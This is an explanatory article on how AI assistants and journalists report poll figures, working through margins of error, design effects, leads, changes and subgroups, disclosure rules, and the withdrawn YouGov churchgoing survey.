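# How AI Systems Should Report Uncertain Numbers from Sources

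## What a poll figure carries and how an assistant handles it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overviews answer many factual questions by searching the web, finding a figure and restating it in a sentence or two. Most of these figures are estimates, such as a country's opinion inferred from a thousand interviews or a drug's effect inferred from tests on some patients. Careful producers also publish how they got the number and how far off it might be, but a short answer has room for only some of that. Opinion polls are the natural place to study which parts assistants include, because pollsters can regularly check their estimates against election results, which makes polling errors better measured than most.

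Early in 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, asked a sample of Americans whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI. Fifty-two percent picked the federal government. An assistant could fairly report this as "52% of Americans want the federal government to take the lead on AI regulation", but the full record of the figure contains more. Most of that record is in the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a topline (the document in which a pollster lists each question with its totals), and the rest is in the press release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

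| Part of the record | This poll |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 52% federal government, 15% state governments, 33% not sure |
| Sample size | 1,330 people |
| Population | "U.S. adults" in the topline, adult citizens in the release |
| Dates of interviews | February 17 to March 20, 2026 |
| Question | Which of the two "should take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Sponsor and fieldwork | Annenberg; the research company SSRS did the interviewing |
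| Method | Probability-based panel, mostly online with a few phone interviews, weighted to national benchmarks |
| Margin of error | ±3.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, with a design effect of 1.68 |

Some of these rows change what the 52% means. A third of the sample had no view, so the federal government leads the states, but there is no large opposing camp. Annenberg also asked people to choose between two levels of government and gave no option to those who want neither to regulate, so shortening the result to "52% want federal regulation of AI" misreports it.

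### The margin of error, worked through

A different 1,330 people would have given a slightly different percentage. Sampling error is the difference between a sample's result and the population's that arises because the pollster asked only some people. The margin of error is the half-width of the range that allows for it. For one percentage from a simple random sample, in which everybody has the same chance of selection, the formula is

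margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving the answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of people in the sample. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a sample's share and the true one. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The size of the population appears nowhere, which surprises people: as long as the sample is a small fraction of the whole, 1,330 people measure a country about as precisely as they measure a city.

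The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. Pollsters usually quote the margin for that case for the whole poll, as the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), their professional body in the United States, explains in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). For a simple random sample of 1,330, the size of Annenberg's, that margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,330) ≈ 0.0269, or about ±2.7 points.

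Annenberg published ±3.5. The gap is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate over that of a simple random sample. It arises because some kinds of people answer surveys much more readily than others. Su, Boote and Olzinski (2024), in *Institutions of Democracy National Panel*, give the figures for an earlier wave of the same panel: 52% of the people who completed it had a college degree, against 36% of adult citizens, and only 16% had stopped at high school, against 29%. SSRS corrected this by weighting, so that on average each high-school respondent counted for about 1.7 people and each graduate for about 0.7. The result is more representative, but it leans harder on fewer people. SSRS measures the cost as

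design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

where w is each person's weight. If all the weights are equal, the design effect is 1. If half the sample has a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, it is 1.25. (For the 2026 survey Annenberg estimated the design effect from replicates of the sample and not from this formula, but the quantity plays the same part.)

Variance is the square of the standard error, so the margin grows by the square root of the design effect. The square root of 1.68 is about 1.30, and 2.69 × 1.30 is about 3.5, which matches the published ±3.5. Annenberg's 1,330 weighted interviews are about as precise as 790 from a simple random sample. The same calculation for the earlier wave, with 1,620 people and a design effect of 1.85, gives the ±3.3 that Su and colleagues report. That wave had nearly 300 more interviews, but its margin was only a fifth of a point smaller because its weights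 were more uneven.

When an assistant finds a poll's sample size but not its margin of error, it is worth looking for the margin the pollster published. Putting 1,330 into the textbook formula gives a range about a quarter too narrow, and this error is common enough to worry about. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reached 1,036 adults. The same formula gives ±3.0 percentage points for that sample, but the published margin is ±4.1, which implies a design effect of about 1.8.

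The 95% describes the procedure. If SSRS drew a hundred samples by the same method, about 95 of them would give a percentage within the margin of the true one, and the other five or so would miss by more through chance alone. The Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* applies this to the 2012 presidential race. HuffPost Pollster listed 590 national polls on that race, and about 30 of them should have missed by more than their margin even if every pollster did everything right. An assistant quoting one poll can't tell from the poll itself whether it is one of those 30.

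For the 52%, the range runs from 48.5% to 55.5%. So "a majority of Americans" is already a stronger statement than the sample supports, although a newspaper or an assistant would write it without a second thought. (The margin for the lead of one answer over another, or for a change between two polls, takes a different calculation and is usually larger.)

### What the margin leaves out

Non-sampling error is error from any other cause, such as the wording of the question, who agrees to answer, how the pollster weights the answers, or false answers from respondents. More interviews don't reduce it. If a question's wording pushes answers up by five points, a hundred thousand interviews will still produce the wrong figure, with a very small margin of error.

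A pollster can't simply add the missing part either. AAPOR states that there is "no such thing as a measurable overall margin of error", since nobody can measure the other errors in a given poll. For election polls, the error can be estimated afterwards from the results. Gigafact's fact-check *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a 2016 study of 4,221 late-campaign polls that put the historical margin at ±6 to 7 points, about twice the ±3 usually reported for such polls. No vote will provide a similar check on the 52%, and the multiple from election polls may not apply to other subjects. Election pollsters have to guess who will vote, which isn't necessary in a survey about AI regulation. But many people have thought less about AI regulation than about their vote, and their answers may depend more on the wording.

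Some pollsters conclude that the margin of error does more harm than good. Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, 'Margin of Error' Gets New Scrutiny* (2020) quotes Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, calling it a "fatally flawed metric", and reports that Joshua Clinton, the political scientist who led the profession's review of the 2020 election polls, wanted to banish the term. They object that few people understand it and that, on its own, it makes polls look more accurate than they are. That seems right as a criticism of the bare phrase "margin of error ±3.5", but it is a weaker argument for leaving the margin out. The sampling margin is a lower limit on the uncertainty, so a reader told "52%, give or take at least 3.5 points" is better informed than one told only "52%".

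Even as a minimum estimate of a poll's error, the margin of error depends on how the pollster found the respondents. The formula requires a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of being selected. An opt-in poll questions people who volunteered to take surveys, usually online. Nobody knows what chance a given person had of ending up in it, so sample size alone can't be used to estimate how far the result may be from the truth. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) allows pollsters to give a measure of precision for such polls only with a detailed account of the statistical model behind it. Otherwise, they must state that they provide none and how that may affect the conclusions. Some opt-in pollsters publish a "credibility interval", which has the same plus-or-minus form but rests on assumptions that are hard to check.

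An assistant can apply the margin-of-error formula to a sample of any size, including an opt-in poll of 5,000 volunteers, as easily as to Annenberg's panel. For the opt-in poll it will get ±1.4 points, but that figure is meaningless because the formula assumes a random sample.

Probability panels aren't fully random either. SSRS recruited Annenberg's panel from a random sample of home addresses, but people could decline to join, and only 60% of the panelists it invited to the 2024 wave completed it. In *Assessing the accuracy of estimates for U.S. adults*, the Pew Research Center explains that researchers know the chance of selecting each address or phone number, but not the chance that the selected person joins or keeps answering. Weighting corrects for some of this. Probability panels still differ from opt-in polls because they start from a random draw rather than from whoever volunteered.

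### From search to reply

To produce a sourced figure, an assistant searches, selects pages, reads them, condenses what it read into a reply, and cites its sources. It can lose information about the figure at every step.

To search for a poll figure, the model turns the user's question into one or more queries. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes results that each include an address, a title, the page's content and the date when the site last changed, but no field for the dates of the interviews. If the model mistakes the page's date for the poll's date, it will report a spring survey as an autumn one when the page was edited in autumn. Claude can also skip the search for questions that draw on stable knowledge, in which case the figure comes from its training with no source attached.

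*Selection.* Microsoft offers developers a fast mode that passes the user's question straight to the search engine and builds the answer from the top-ranked results. It also offers a slower mode in which the model directs its own searches. A top-ranked page may not have the full record. Annenberg's press release gives the 52% but not the 15% or the 33%, and it refers readers to the topline for the exact wording. A news story or a poll aggregator, a website that lists or averages polls by many firms, may include less.

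Even the topline exists in two versions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared in a new edition in August, which added a summer survey and reprinted the spring results. The 52% is the same in both editions. But the analysts had redrawn the party groups, so the share of independents who thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI changed from 72% to 61% in the same interviews. They also relabeled one item from "Relations between the United States and China" to "U.S. competition with China", though the answers were the same. Those are different questions, and an assistant that opens only the August edition has no reason to suspect an earlier wording.

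The model often sees only part of a page it reads. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that filters the results before Claude reads them. OpenAI gives developers a setting for how much text from the search results the model receives, and its reasoning models can look for a phrase within a page instead of reading from the top. Limiting the text this way is sensible, but it can leave out methods notes. Annenberg's May topline gives the margin of error on the first page and the 52% on the fifth. The press release gives the 52% in the middle and the margin near the end. A filter that keeps only the passages about regulation would drop the margin from both.

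*Compression.* When the model writes its sentence or two, it can still lose details it has read. At this step, "should take the lead" turns into "should regulate", adult citizens turn into "Americans", and the third who weren't sure drop out. Better instructions or training could most directly change this step, because the model already has the information it leaves out, whereas the earlier losses come from what the system fetched.

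A citation link can give readers many of the details an answer leaves out, provided they follow it and it leads to the right page. Anthropic's citations include at most 150 characters of the cited text. In Annenberg's release, the sentence containing the 52% figure takes up 118 characters and the margin of error is many paragraphs further down, so a citation of that sentence would omit the margin. OpenAI notes that its models often consult more sources than they cite, so an assistant might take a figure from one page and its caveats from another, but cite only one.

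### Two kinds of doubt

Suppose an assistant has the topline open at the right table. It can be almost certain that Annenberg reports 52%, but the actual share of adults who hold that view could easily be 49% or 55%, and non-sampling error could put it further from 52%. Source uncertainty (doubt about how the source measured the figure) is therefore considerable, while model uncertainty (doubt about whether the AI system found, read or recalled the figure correctly) is close to zero.

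Model uncertainty would be much larger if the assistant were working from memory or from a garbled copy of the table. The row directly below the full sample shows 57% for Democrats. An assistant that read one row too low would report 57% for the whole country, a mistake the margin of error doesn't cover.

Opening the document again can remove most model uncertainty, but reducing source uncertainty takes other surveys, asked in other ways. Ordinary English uses the same hedges for both. "About 52%" might mean that the poll is imprecise or that the assistant isn't sure it has the number right, so the reader can't tell whether to look for a second poll or click the link. A general warning doesn't resolve this. In *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google tells users that its AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes", which is honest about the model but irrelevant to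 the poll. Finding out how well language models can judge their own numbers requires experiments.

AAPOR asks researchers to disclose twelve kinds of information when they release a poll result, including the exact question wording and, for probability samples, the margin of error. ESOMAR, an international association of market researchers, sets a shorter minimum for any published report of a poll: the research company, the sponsor, the population, the sample size, the mode of interview and the dates. That list omits both the wording and the margin of error, so the professionals don't agree on what comes first. In AP-NORC's survey, 71% of adults said it was extremely or very important that factual information come with an explanation of how it was gathered, but that is easy to tell a pollster, and far fewer may ever open a methods report. An assistant has room for perhaps thirty words beyond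 the figure itself, so it has to choose which parts of the record to include and which to leave to the linked source.

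## News reports of polls: leads, changes and small groups

Researchers have spent decades checking how well journalists summarize polls in a sentence or two. A reporter usually works from a pollster's press release, much as an AI assistant works from a web page, and has to leave most of it out. Reporters write more often that A is leading, is gaining or has a problem with young voters, and only rarely that 48% support A. Claims about leads, gains and small groups compare two percentages or use only part of the sample, so the poll's published margin of error doesn't apply to them. The right margin is usually larger, sometimes three times as large.

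### Who is ahead

Suppose a poll of 1,000 people puts candidate A at 48% and candidate B at 45%, with a published margin of ±3.1 points. That margin applies to each percentage separately. The margin on A's 3-point lead is larger, because the lead depends on both percentages and their errors tend to go in opposite directions. A sample that happens to contain too many A supporters will usually contain too few B supporters. Comparing the lead with the published margin therefore makes the lead look more certain than it is.

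To find the right margin, score each respondent 1 for choosing A, −1 for choosing B and 0 for anything else. The average score is the lead, p₁ − p₂. The squared score is 1 for everyone who chose A or B and 0 for the rest, so its average is p₁ + p₂. Variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which gives

margin for a lead = 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

In the example, the lead's margin of error is 1.96 × √((0.93 − 0.0009)/1,000) ≈ 0.060, or about 6 points. A leads by 3 points, so A could be anywhere from 9 points ahead to 3 behind. If the pollster's weights were as uneven as those in Annenberg's survey, the margin would be nearly 8 points.

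The Pew Research Center's rule of thumb is that the margin of error for a lead is about twice the margin for one candidate. This works when two candidates share almost the whole vote, but it is too strict in a country with many parties. If one party has 20% and another 15%, the formula gives ±3.7 points, while doubling the published margin gives ±6.2. An assistant that doubled the margin would dismiss a five-point lead that the sample supports. Since the formula needs only the two percentages and the sample size, an assistant has little reason to double the margin instead.

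News organisations base their wording rules on the same shortcut. The National Press Foundation's *Polls Are Ever-Important* reports Emily Swanson's advice to reporters at the Associated Press (AP). Under her rule, a candidate is described as leading if the lead is more than twice the margin of error, and as "apparently leading" or "slightly ahead" if it is between one and two margins. Below one margin, the race is described as close or about even. The table applies her rule to the poll of 1,000, with A and B together on 93%. The middle column gives the chance that A is really ahead, if sampling error were the only error and nobody knew anything else about the race.

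| A's lead in the poll | Chance that A is really ahead | Swanson's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 63% | Close or about even |
| 3 points | 84% | Close or about even |
| 4 points | 91% | Apparently leading or slightly ahead |
| 6 points | 98% | Apparently leading or slightly ahead |
| 7 points | 99% | Leading |

The rule's caution is justified. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, an analysis of 10,443 American election polls, found errors roughly twice as large as the formula allows. With errors of that size, the 84% falls to about 69%.

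Still, 69% is more than 50%, so "statistical tie" misleads as well. The phrase sounds rigorous, and reporters use it for leads inside the margin of error, but the poll doesn't show that the race is tied. A lead of 3 points, give or take 6, is as compatible with a true lead of 6 as with a tie. An older AP entry, reproduced in *AP Stylebook on polls and surveys*, tells reporters to avoid "statistical dead heat" because the term is wrong if there is any difference between the candidates. A later AP explainer, which This Is Tucson republished, describes a two-point difference as not "statistically meaningful". That is a little too strong, because even a two-point lead is some evidence, though weak, that the leading candidate is really ahead.

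The evidence also adds up across polls. If four polls of 1,000 people each showed A ahead by 3, the combined margin would be half as wide, about ±3, and the lead would just reach it. A reporter who took the polls one at a time would have announced four ties. (This assumes that the four pollsters didn't share a bias, which they often do.)

KUT's *Margin Of Error* describes an MSNBC discussion that contained both mistakes. The discussion was about a poll that put Joe Biden fourth in Iowa. The host, Joe Scarborough, trusted the ranking too much and took it as a sign that Biden's campaign was struggling. His co-host, Willie Geist, disregarded the ranking and replied that given the margin of error it was "statistically" a four-way tie. Either of them could have said, in hardly more words, that Biden was in fourth place but the top four were too close to rank with confidence.

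### What has changed

A comparison between two polls contains two sampling errors. If the pollster drew the samples separately, the variances add:

margin for a change = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and n₁ now belong to the first poll and p₂ and n₂ to the second. Two polls of 1,000 people with results near 50% give about ±4.4 points. A candidate who climbs from 46% to 50% has therefore gained less than chance alone could produce. For a change in the lead, the margin is larger again, about ±8.4 points. A could go from three points ahead to five points behind, which would open most news bulletins, without anybody having changed their mind.

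Annenberg repeated its AI questions in the summer of 2026. If each of two waves has a margin of error of ±3.5 points, the margin for a change between them would be about ±5 points. It is smaller if a panel interviews some of the same people both times, because part of the sampling error cancels. Both waves must also ask the same question and define groups the same way. When Annenberg changed how it defined its party groups, its figure for independents moved by 11 points, even though the interviews were the same.

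The closest study of how reporters handle changes like these is *News Reporting of Opinion Polls*, by the Danish researchers Bhatti and Pedersen (2016). They examined whether coverage gives readers any information about statistical uncertainty, whether journalists' claims about who is up or down are statistically justified, and whether articles that print the methods also interpret the numbers properly. The second question matters most for auditing an assistant, because answering it means checking the claim itself instead of looking for a caveat near it. The study, which covered hundreds of articles according to Undark's *Pollsters Blew Last Year’s Election and This Year’s*, found that "a large share" of the journalists' interpretations were not statistically justified. The journalists had treated, in the study's words, "statistical noise as meaningful variation".

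Larsen and Fazekas (2019), in *Transforming Stability into Change*, asked which polls get into the news. With help from polling firms and media outlets, they collected all 487 regular polls of voting intentions in Denmark between the 2011 election and the 2015 campaign, including unreported ones. They then collected 4,147 articles that newspapers and two television companies published within six days of a poll. Research assistants coded 500 articles by hand, and a machine-learning model trained on their coding labelled the rest. The model matched the human coders on 84% of headlines and on 98% of articles when judging whether they mentioned uncertainty.

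For each poll, Larsen and Fazekas tested whether support for any of the eight parties had changed significantly since the same firm's previous poll. In 82% of polls, no party's support had. Yet 58% of the articles had a headline about a party gaining or losing, and 86% didn't mention uncertainty anywhere.

Part of the gap comes from which polls editors choose to cover. A poll with a fairly large total change (one standard deviation above the average) got about 9.4 articles, and one with a fairly small change got 5.7. The same relationship appeared among the 392 polls in which no party had changed significantly, so editors were favouring larger random fluctuations over smaller ones. Across the middle range of polls, the biggest gain or loss for any party was typically 1.7 points, which is within the ±3.5-point margin of error for a change in the support of a party on 20% in two polls of 1,000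 people each.

Choosing polls to cover because they show large changes does more harm than choosing them at random would. A poll that shows an unusually large change also has, on average, an unusually large sampling error, so the next poll will tend to move back. The most widely covered poll in the Danish data, with 131 articles, put the prime minister's party at a historic low of 16.9%.

Once a poll was in the news, small changes got headlines about change nearly as often as large ones did. Articles about larger changes quoted more politicians and experts and were less likely to mention the margin of error, although readers of those articles have the most use for it.

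A change between two polls can be real even if it isn't statistically significant. A party that loses half a point a month will show no significant change between nearly any two neighbouring polls, but will be six points down after a year. Danish voters did move a good deal over the whole period. The total change between the 2011 and 2015 elections was about 16 points, while 90% of the polls showed a change of less than 5.5 points on the same scale. This is a reason to report the trend over many polls, but it doesn't justify a headline about the latest one.

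Significance tests can also mislead when there are many parties. *The methodology behind political opinion polls requires increasingly greater attention*, by the Danish polling firm Epinion, points out that a poll before the 2026 election involved twelve tests, one for each party. If no party's support had changed and the tests were independent, at least one of the twelve would still be "significant" in 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% of polls. With eight parties, it would be about a third. Larsen and Fazekas found significant changes in only 18% of their polls, fewer than this calculation predicts. This may be because weighting by past vote can make one firm's polls steadier than simple random samples. It remains unclear how many of the 18% reflected real changes.

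Similar habits show up elsewhere. Pacific Standard's *How Does the Media Choose Which Election Polls to Cover?* reports a study by Kathleen Searles and two colleagues, who found that American television in 2008 gave more coverage to polls with bigger changes in the margin between Obama and McCain. Per Oleskog Tryggvason reviewed how three Swedish newspapers presented polls in their headline reports, and the science news service idw sums up the result as "little respect for statistical uncertainties". In their later book, Larsen and Fazekas conclude that politicians, experts and the public share journalists' strong preference for change. *Reporting Public Opinion*, the University of Oslo's announcement of a talk on the book, lists data from the United Kingdom as well as Denmark.

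Changes that are only noise are a particular problem for assistants because people often ask them for explanations. A user who asks "why is the party falling in the polls?" assumes that it is falling. An assistant can easily find a gaffe or a bad budget from the same week, and the explanation will sound just as plausible if the fall was noise. An assistant should therefore check that a change is real before explaining it.

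An assistant that answers from news stories is also affected by which polls the press chooses to cover, so it will find more stories about polls that showed a jump. Its picture of a race may also depend on whether it cites established or newer outlets. Zhang, Lee and Pak (2025), in *Uncertain Election Polls, Uncertain News Coverage*, matched news stories to the 94 polls that 24 firms published in 18 days before South Korea's presidential election of June 2025. Among 67 outlets, the established ones drew on a wider range of pollsters, though they preferred well-known firms. Newer outlets relied on fewer pollsters and gave more visibility to the less credible ones.

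### Small groups

A subgroup's margin of error depends on the subgroup's size, not the whole sample's. For 100 people and a result near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/100) ≈ 0.098, or about ±10 points. For 200 people it is ±7 points, the figure The Journalist's Resource gives reporters. If 45% of 100 young voters in a poll favour candidate A, the true share could be anywhere from 35% to 55%, so the poll can't show which candidate most young voters prefer.

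Comparisons between subgroups are less certain still. The difference between two groups of 100, such as young men and young women, has a margin of error of about ±14 points, and so does the change in one such group from one poll to the next. A reported ten-point drop in A's support among under-30s may only reflect that the second poll sampled a different hundred people.

Pollsters often leave out the size of a subgroup, which makes its margin of error hard to check. AAPOR's code requires members to publish the number of interviews with the results, but gives them 30 days to supply a subgroup's size on request. An assistant can't wait that long, but it can estimate the margin. If the group is a tenth of the sample, its margin is √10, or about 3.2, times the published one, so Annenberg's ±3.5 would become about ±11. If Democrats made up a third of Annenberg's sample, the factor would be √3,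 and their 57% would have a margin of about ±6. This assumes that the weights are about as uneven inside the group as outside it. The estimate is rough, but much better than attaching the ±3.5 to every row of the table.

Michael Traugott, a former AAPOR president, reminds readers in *Reading the 2026 Polls* that margins of error are wider for subgroups such as young or independent voters. He also notes that large national newspapers often employ a polling expert, while local outlets have to seek outside advice, for example from AAPOR or a nearby university. An assistant can quickly calculate a subgroup's margin without an expert.

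### Who has to disclose what

Some countries regulate how people publish election polls, and a few of the rules reach beyond the pollster to whoever passes the results on. Section 326 of the Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2000), in the text current to June 2026, applies to the first person who transmits the results to the public during an election period, and to "any person who transmits them to the public within 24 hours" after that. With the results they must give

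- the sponsor and the organisation that conducted the survey,
- the dates and the population,
- the number of people contacted,
- the margin of error "if applicable", and
- the address of the website with the full report.

Outside broadcasting, they must also give the wording of the questions. Under section 327, they must say if a survey didn't use recognised statistical methods.

The number contacted is an odd item to choose because it can be far larger than the number who answered. An assistant that put it into the formula would get a margin that is much too narrow. The sponsor's full report must also give the number of participants.

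Read literally, section 326 covers an assistant that restates a campaign poll on the evening it appears, if a reply to one user counts as transmitting results "to the public". Sections 326 and 327 contain nothing on that question or on AI. The duty lapses a day after the poll appears and applies only during an election period.

French law covers more polls. *Loi n° 77-808 du 19 juillet 1977* (1977), as published by the regulator, the Commission des sondages, with amendments to 2017, applies to any published poll with a direct or indirect link to the electoral debate. The first publication must name the pollster, the sponsor and any separate buyer. It must also give the number of people interviewed, the dates, the full text of the questions and the margins of error, and state that every poll has such margins. A news outlet may put the questions and margins on its website instead if it gives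 the address.

French pollsters may state margins of error "par référence à la méthode aléatoire" (by reference to random sampling), so a pollster who didn't draw a random sample can publish the margin that a random one would have had. AAPOR's code forbids American pollsters to do this unless they describe in detail the model behind the figure. When an assistant reads "±3 points" in a French newspaper and in an American one, the two figures may therefore be different kinds of number.

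The commission can order anyone who publishes a poll unlawfully, or in a way that distorts its results, to publish a correction. Breaking the law carries a fine of €75,000. There is no known case of the commission using these powers against an AI assistant. On the day before a vote and on polling day, nobody may publish or comment on a new election poll, and people may keep discussing older ones only if they name the pollster, the outlet that first published the poll and the date. This naming requirement would suit AI assistants fairly well, though in general elections it applies for only two days.

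For the rest of the campaign, only the first publication of a poll has to give the details. One of the people behind that provision told an inquiry of the Assemblée nationale in 2025 that this had been very naive. Polling firms post the complete version on some obscure website first, and the newspapers and broadcasters that follow can leave the details out. *Proposition de loi visant à renforcer l’encadrement de l’usage* (Léaument, Panot and colleagues, 2026), a bill before the same assembly, would have pollsters present results as ranges that reflect the margin of error, and would extend the law to news organisations that report polls published abroad. As introduced, the bill leaves the first-publication rule in place.

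Professional codes bind only the people who sign up to them. AAPOR members revised their code in June 2026, and AAPOR (2026) listed easier access to the disclosures among the changes. Members must now make a reasonable effort to let people find the information "without requiring the reader to navigate multiple sources or links". This may help assistants more than any rule addressed to them, because an assistant that opens only one page will more often find the margin of error there. Under the code, members should also correct distortions of their data and make good-faith efforts to reach everyone who saw them. A pollster can do this when a newspaper distorts its figures, but has no way to find out who saw them when a chatbot garbles them in private conversations.

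The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires members to disclose a poll's client, dates, method and population, the percentages behind their conclusions, and the sample's size and geographic coverage. They should add the question wording where practical. Members who publish voting intentions must also state that, based on past elections, a party's true support has a 9 in 10 chance of being within 4 points of the estimate. That range covers every kind of error that an election can reveal, not only sampling error. The council has no remit to police methods, and a member who discloses them has met the rules, according to the British Polling Council's *Making A Complaint*. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat membership as a sign that a poll is good.

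The AP's guidance is the closest to an assistant's job because it is for people who write about polls. The 2018 chapter on polls, copied in *For Newsrooms* (2018), states that for a random sample the potential error "must be included in a story about a poll’s results". Lauren Easton's *Updating our polling guidance* quotes the chapter's most demanding rule, that results previewing an election "must never be the lead, headline or single subject of any story". The AP can enforce this rule on its own staff, but an assistant cannot follow it literally when a user asks only who is ahead. The assistant can still avoid treating one poll as the whole answer.

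### Printing the margin and using it

News reports often leave out basic information about a poll. *Reporting the polls* (Louwerse and van Dijk, 2021) collects 13 earlier studies of news coverage from ten countries. On average, 79% of reports named the polling firm, half gave the dates, 43% gave the sample size and only a quarter gave the margin of error. In Spain, where the law requires the margin of error, 46% of articles included it. The highest figure for the margin of error, 84%, came from just 37 front-page articles in Denmark, which can explain why it is so far above the 14% that Larsen and Fazekas's much larger collection implies.

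News media in at least one country now give the margin of error more often. The Loop's *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes?* reports that German media gave it with 2% of poll results between 1980 and 2002, and in 23% of reports before the 2021 election. It was usually in small print below the figures or at the end.

There is decent evidence that giving a margin in small print doesn't help if the headline ignores it. Louwerse and van Dijk cite a 2003 study by Stephanie Larson of American network news, in which half of the reports that gave a margin misinterpreted it, mostly by announcing a leader whose lead was inside the margin. These reports met the disclosure standard but still misled viewers. Readers don't reliably catch such mistakes either. In the experiment in *Coverage of Public Opinion Polls*, 495 readers noticed errors in poll stories only when there were a great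 many. The 51 journalists in the same project agreed that such stories often contain errors.

A checklist of disclosed items would be as poor a test of an assistant as it is of a news report. "A has pulled ahead, 48% to 45% (margin of error ±3.1)" passes the checklist but makes two errors. The poll can't show that A has pulled ahead, and the margin in brackets isn't the margin for the lead. "A is slightly ahead, but the gap is small enough to be chance" is the better sentence, even though it contains no margin. The margin is still worth printing because it lets a careful reader check the claim, but the claim has to be consistent with the margin first.

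Pollsters' own reports seem to affect news coverage more than the rules do. Louwerse and van Dijk mention a Canadian study of stories about parties rising or falling between polls, in which journalists misread a change whenever the pollster had misread it. Their own study covers Dutch newspapers and news websites in the five weeks before national elections between 2010 and 2017. When a pollster's report included the margin of error, journalists were more likely to print it and to interpret the difference between two parties correctly. The effect was clearest when the pollster gave a party "15–19 seats" instead of 17, which left journalists no single figure to report without the uncertainty.

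This is a correlation, and it may arise because careful pollsters attract careful reporters. The pattern also may not carry over to AI assistants. A language model that has to answer in one sentence can easily turn "15–19 seats" into "about 17", and the reader would not know that the pollster had declined to give a single number.

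## The withdrawn YouGov church survey: errors a margin of error does not cover

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity in Britain, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report on churchgoing in England and Wales. Its main evidence was online surveys by the polling company YouGov of 19,101 adults in 2018 and 13,146 in 2024. The share who said they went to church at least once a month rose from 8% to 12%. Among 18- to 24-year-olds it rose from 4% to 16%, according to Lamb's CNN story *No miraculous rebirth of UK churchgoing, polling firm admits*.

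The rise easily passes the test for a change between two polls. If both surveys were simple random samples, its margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/19,101 + 0.12 × 0.88/13,146) ≈ 0.0068

or about ±0.7 points. The 4-point rise is nearly six times as large. Uneven weighting couldn't explain it either, because the design effect would have to be about 35 (Annenberg's was 1.68) before the rise fell within its margin. A journalist or an AI assistant who knew the formula would have trusted the finding more than one who didn't.

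Eleven months later the Bible Society withdrew the report, because YouGov had found fraudulent responses in the 2024 data.

### From publication to withdrawal

The report was widely publicized, and evangelical churches and commentators promoted it, but some people doubted it early on. Tim Wyatt, a journalist who had written about churchgoing statistics for a decade, told CNN the result was "such an extraordinary outlier" that he was immediately suspicious. David Voas, a social scientist at University College London, said experts had spent most of a year telling the society why the figures were probably wrong. The problems he lists in The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* (2026) are bogus respondents, people who answered more than once, and people overseas who wanted the rewards.

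Early in 2026, the Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compared opt-in surveys on religion with surveys that recruit people at random. The random samples showed no clear sign of a revival. Pew also looked at how the press had covered the evidence against one. In December 2025, the political scientist John Curtice had published a briefing paper concluding that the British Social Attitudes survey did not replicate the Bible Society's finding. The paper got no media coverage in its first three weeks, while The Guardian and Sky News kept citing *The Quiet Revival* uncritically.

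The Bible Society delayed publication for three months while its researchers questioned YouGov about weighting, sampling error, people dropping out of the panel and other possible problems. But clients can't see YouGov's fraud-detection systems, and YouGov repeatedly assured the society that the data were sound. YouGov rechecked the data when the media first took an interest, and found nothing wrong. A later review, with newer tools, showed that the company had failed to apply some of its anti-fraud measures properly in 2024. YouGov told the society in early March 2026, and the society withdrew the report on 26 March. YouGov said the error made "a few points difference to the key result".

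The design of the survey made the fraud more harmful. Research Live reports in *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* that YouGov set quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity to get a representative sample of young people from each ethnic group. Few genuine panelists fit such a narrow combination, so people who falsely claim to fit it take up a larger share of the places. According to YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, the company also interviewed extra regular churchgoers and weighted them back to the level of churchgoing in the main sample. This is normal practice, but it can't correct a main sample in which fake churchgoers have already inflated that level.

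YouGov and the society planned to repeat the survey in spring 2026 with about 13,000 people. The society also planned probability surveys with other companies and hoped to report in the autumn. No results seem to have appeared as of early December 2026.

The withdrawn survey can't show whether churchgoing rose, so that question has to be settled with other data. The Bible Society still believes there is a revival and has published a second report that relies on other evidence.

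### Why 13,146 interviews didn't help

The best comparison is the British Social Attitudes survey, which the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) runs every year with a random sample of addresses. Pew's analysis gives the survey's figures for people who identify as Christian and go to church at least monthly.

| | YouGov for the Bible Society | British Social Attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Type of sample | Opt-in panel | Random sample of addresses |
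| Adults interviewed | 19,101 and 13,146 | More than 3,000 a year |
| Area | England and Wales | England, Wales and Scotland |
| Monthly churchgoers, 2018 | 8% | 12% |
| Monthly churchgoers, 2024 | 12% | 9% |
| Change | +4 points | −3 points |
| Margin for the change, if the samples were simple random ones | ±0.7 points | About ±1.5 points |

Both changes are larger than their margins of error, and they go in opposite directions. Scotland is too small to explain the disagreement, so at least one of the surveys must contain a large error that its margin does not cover.

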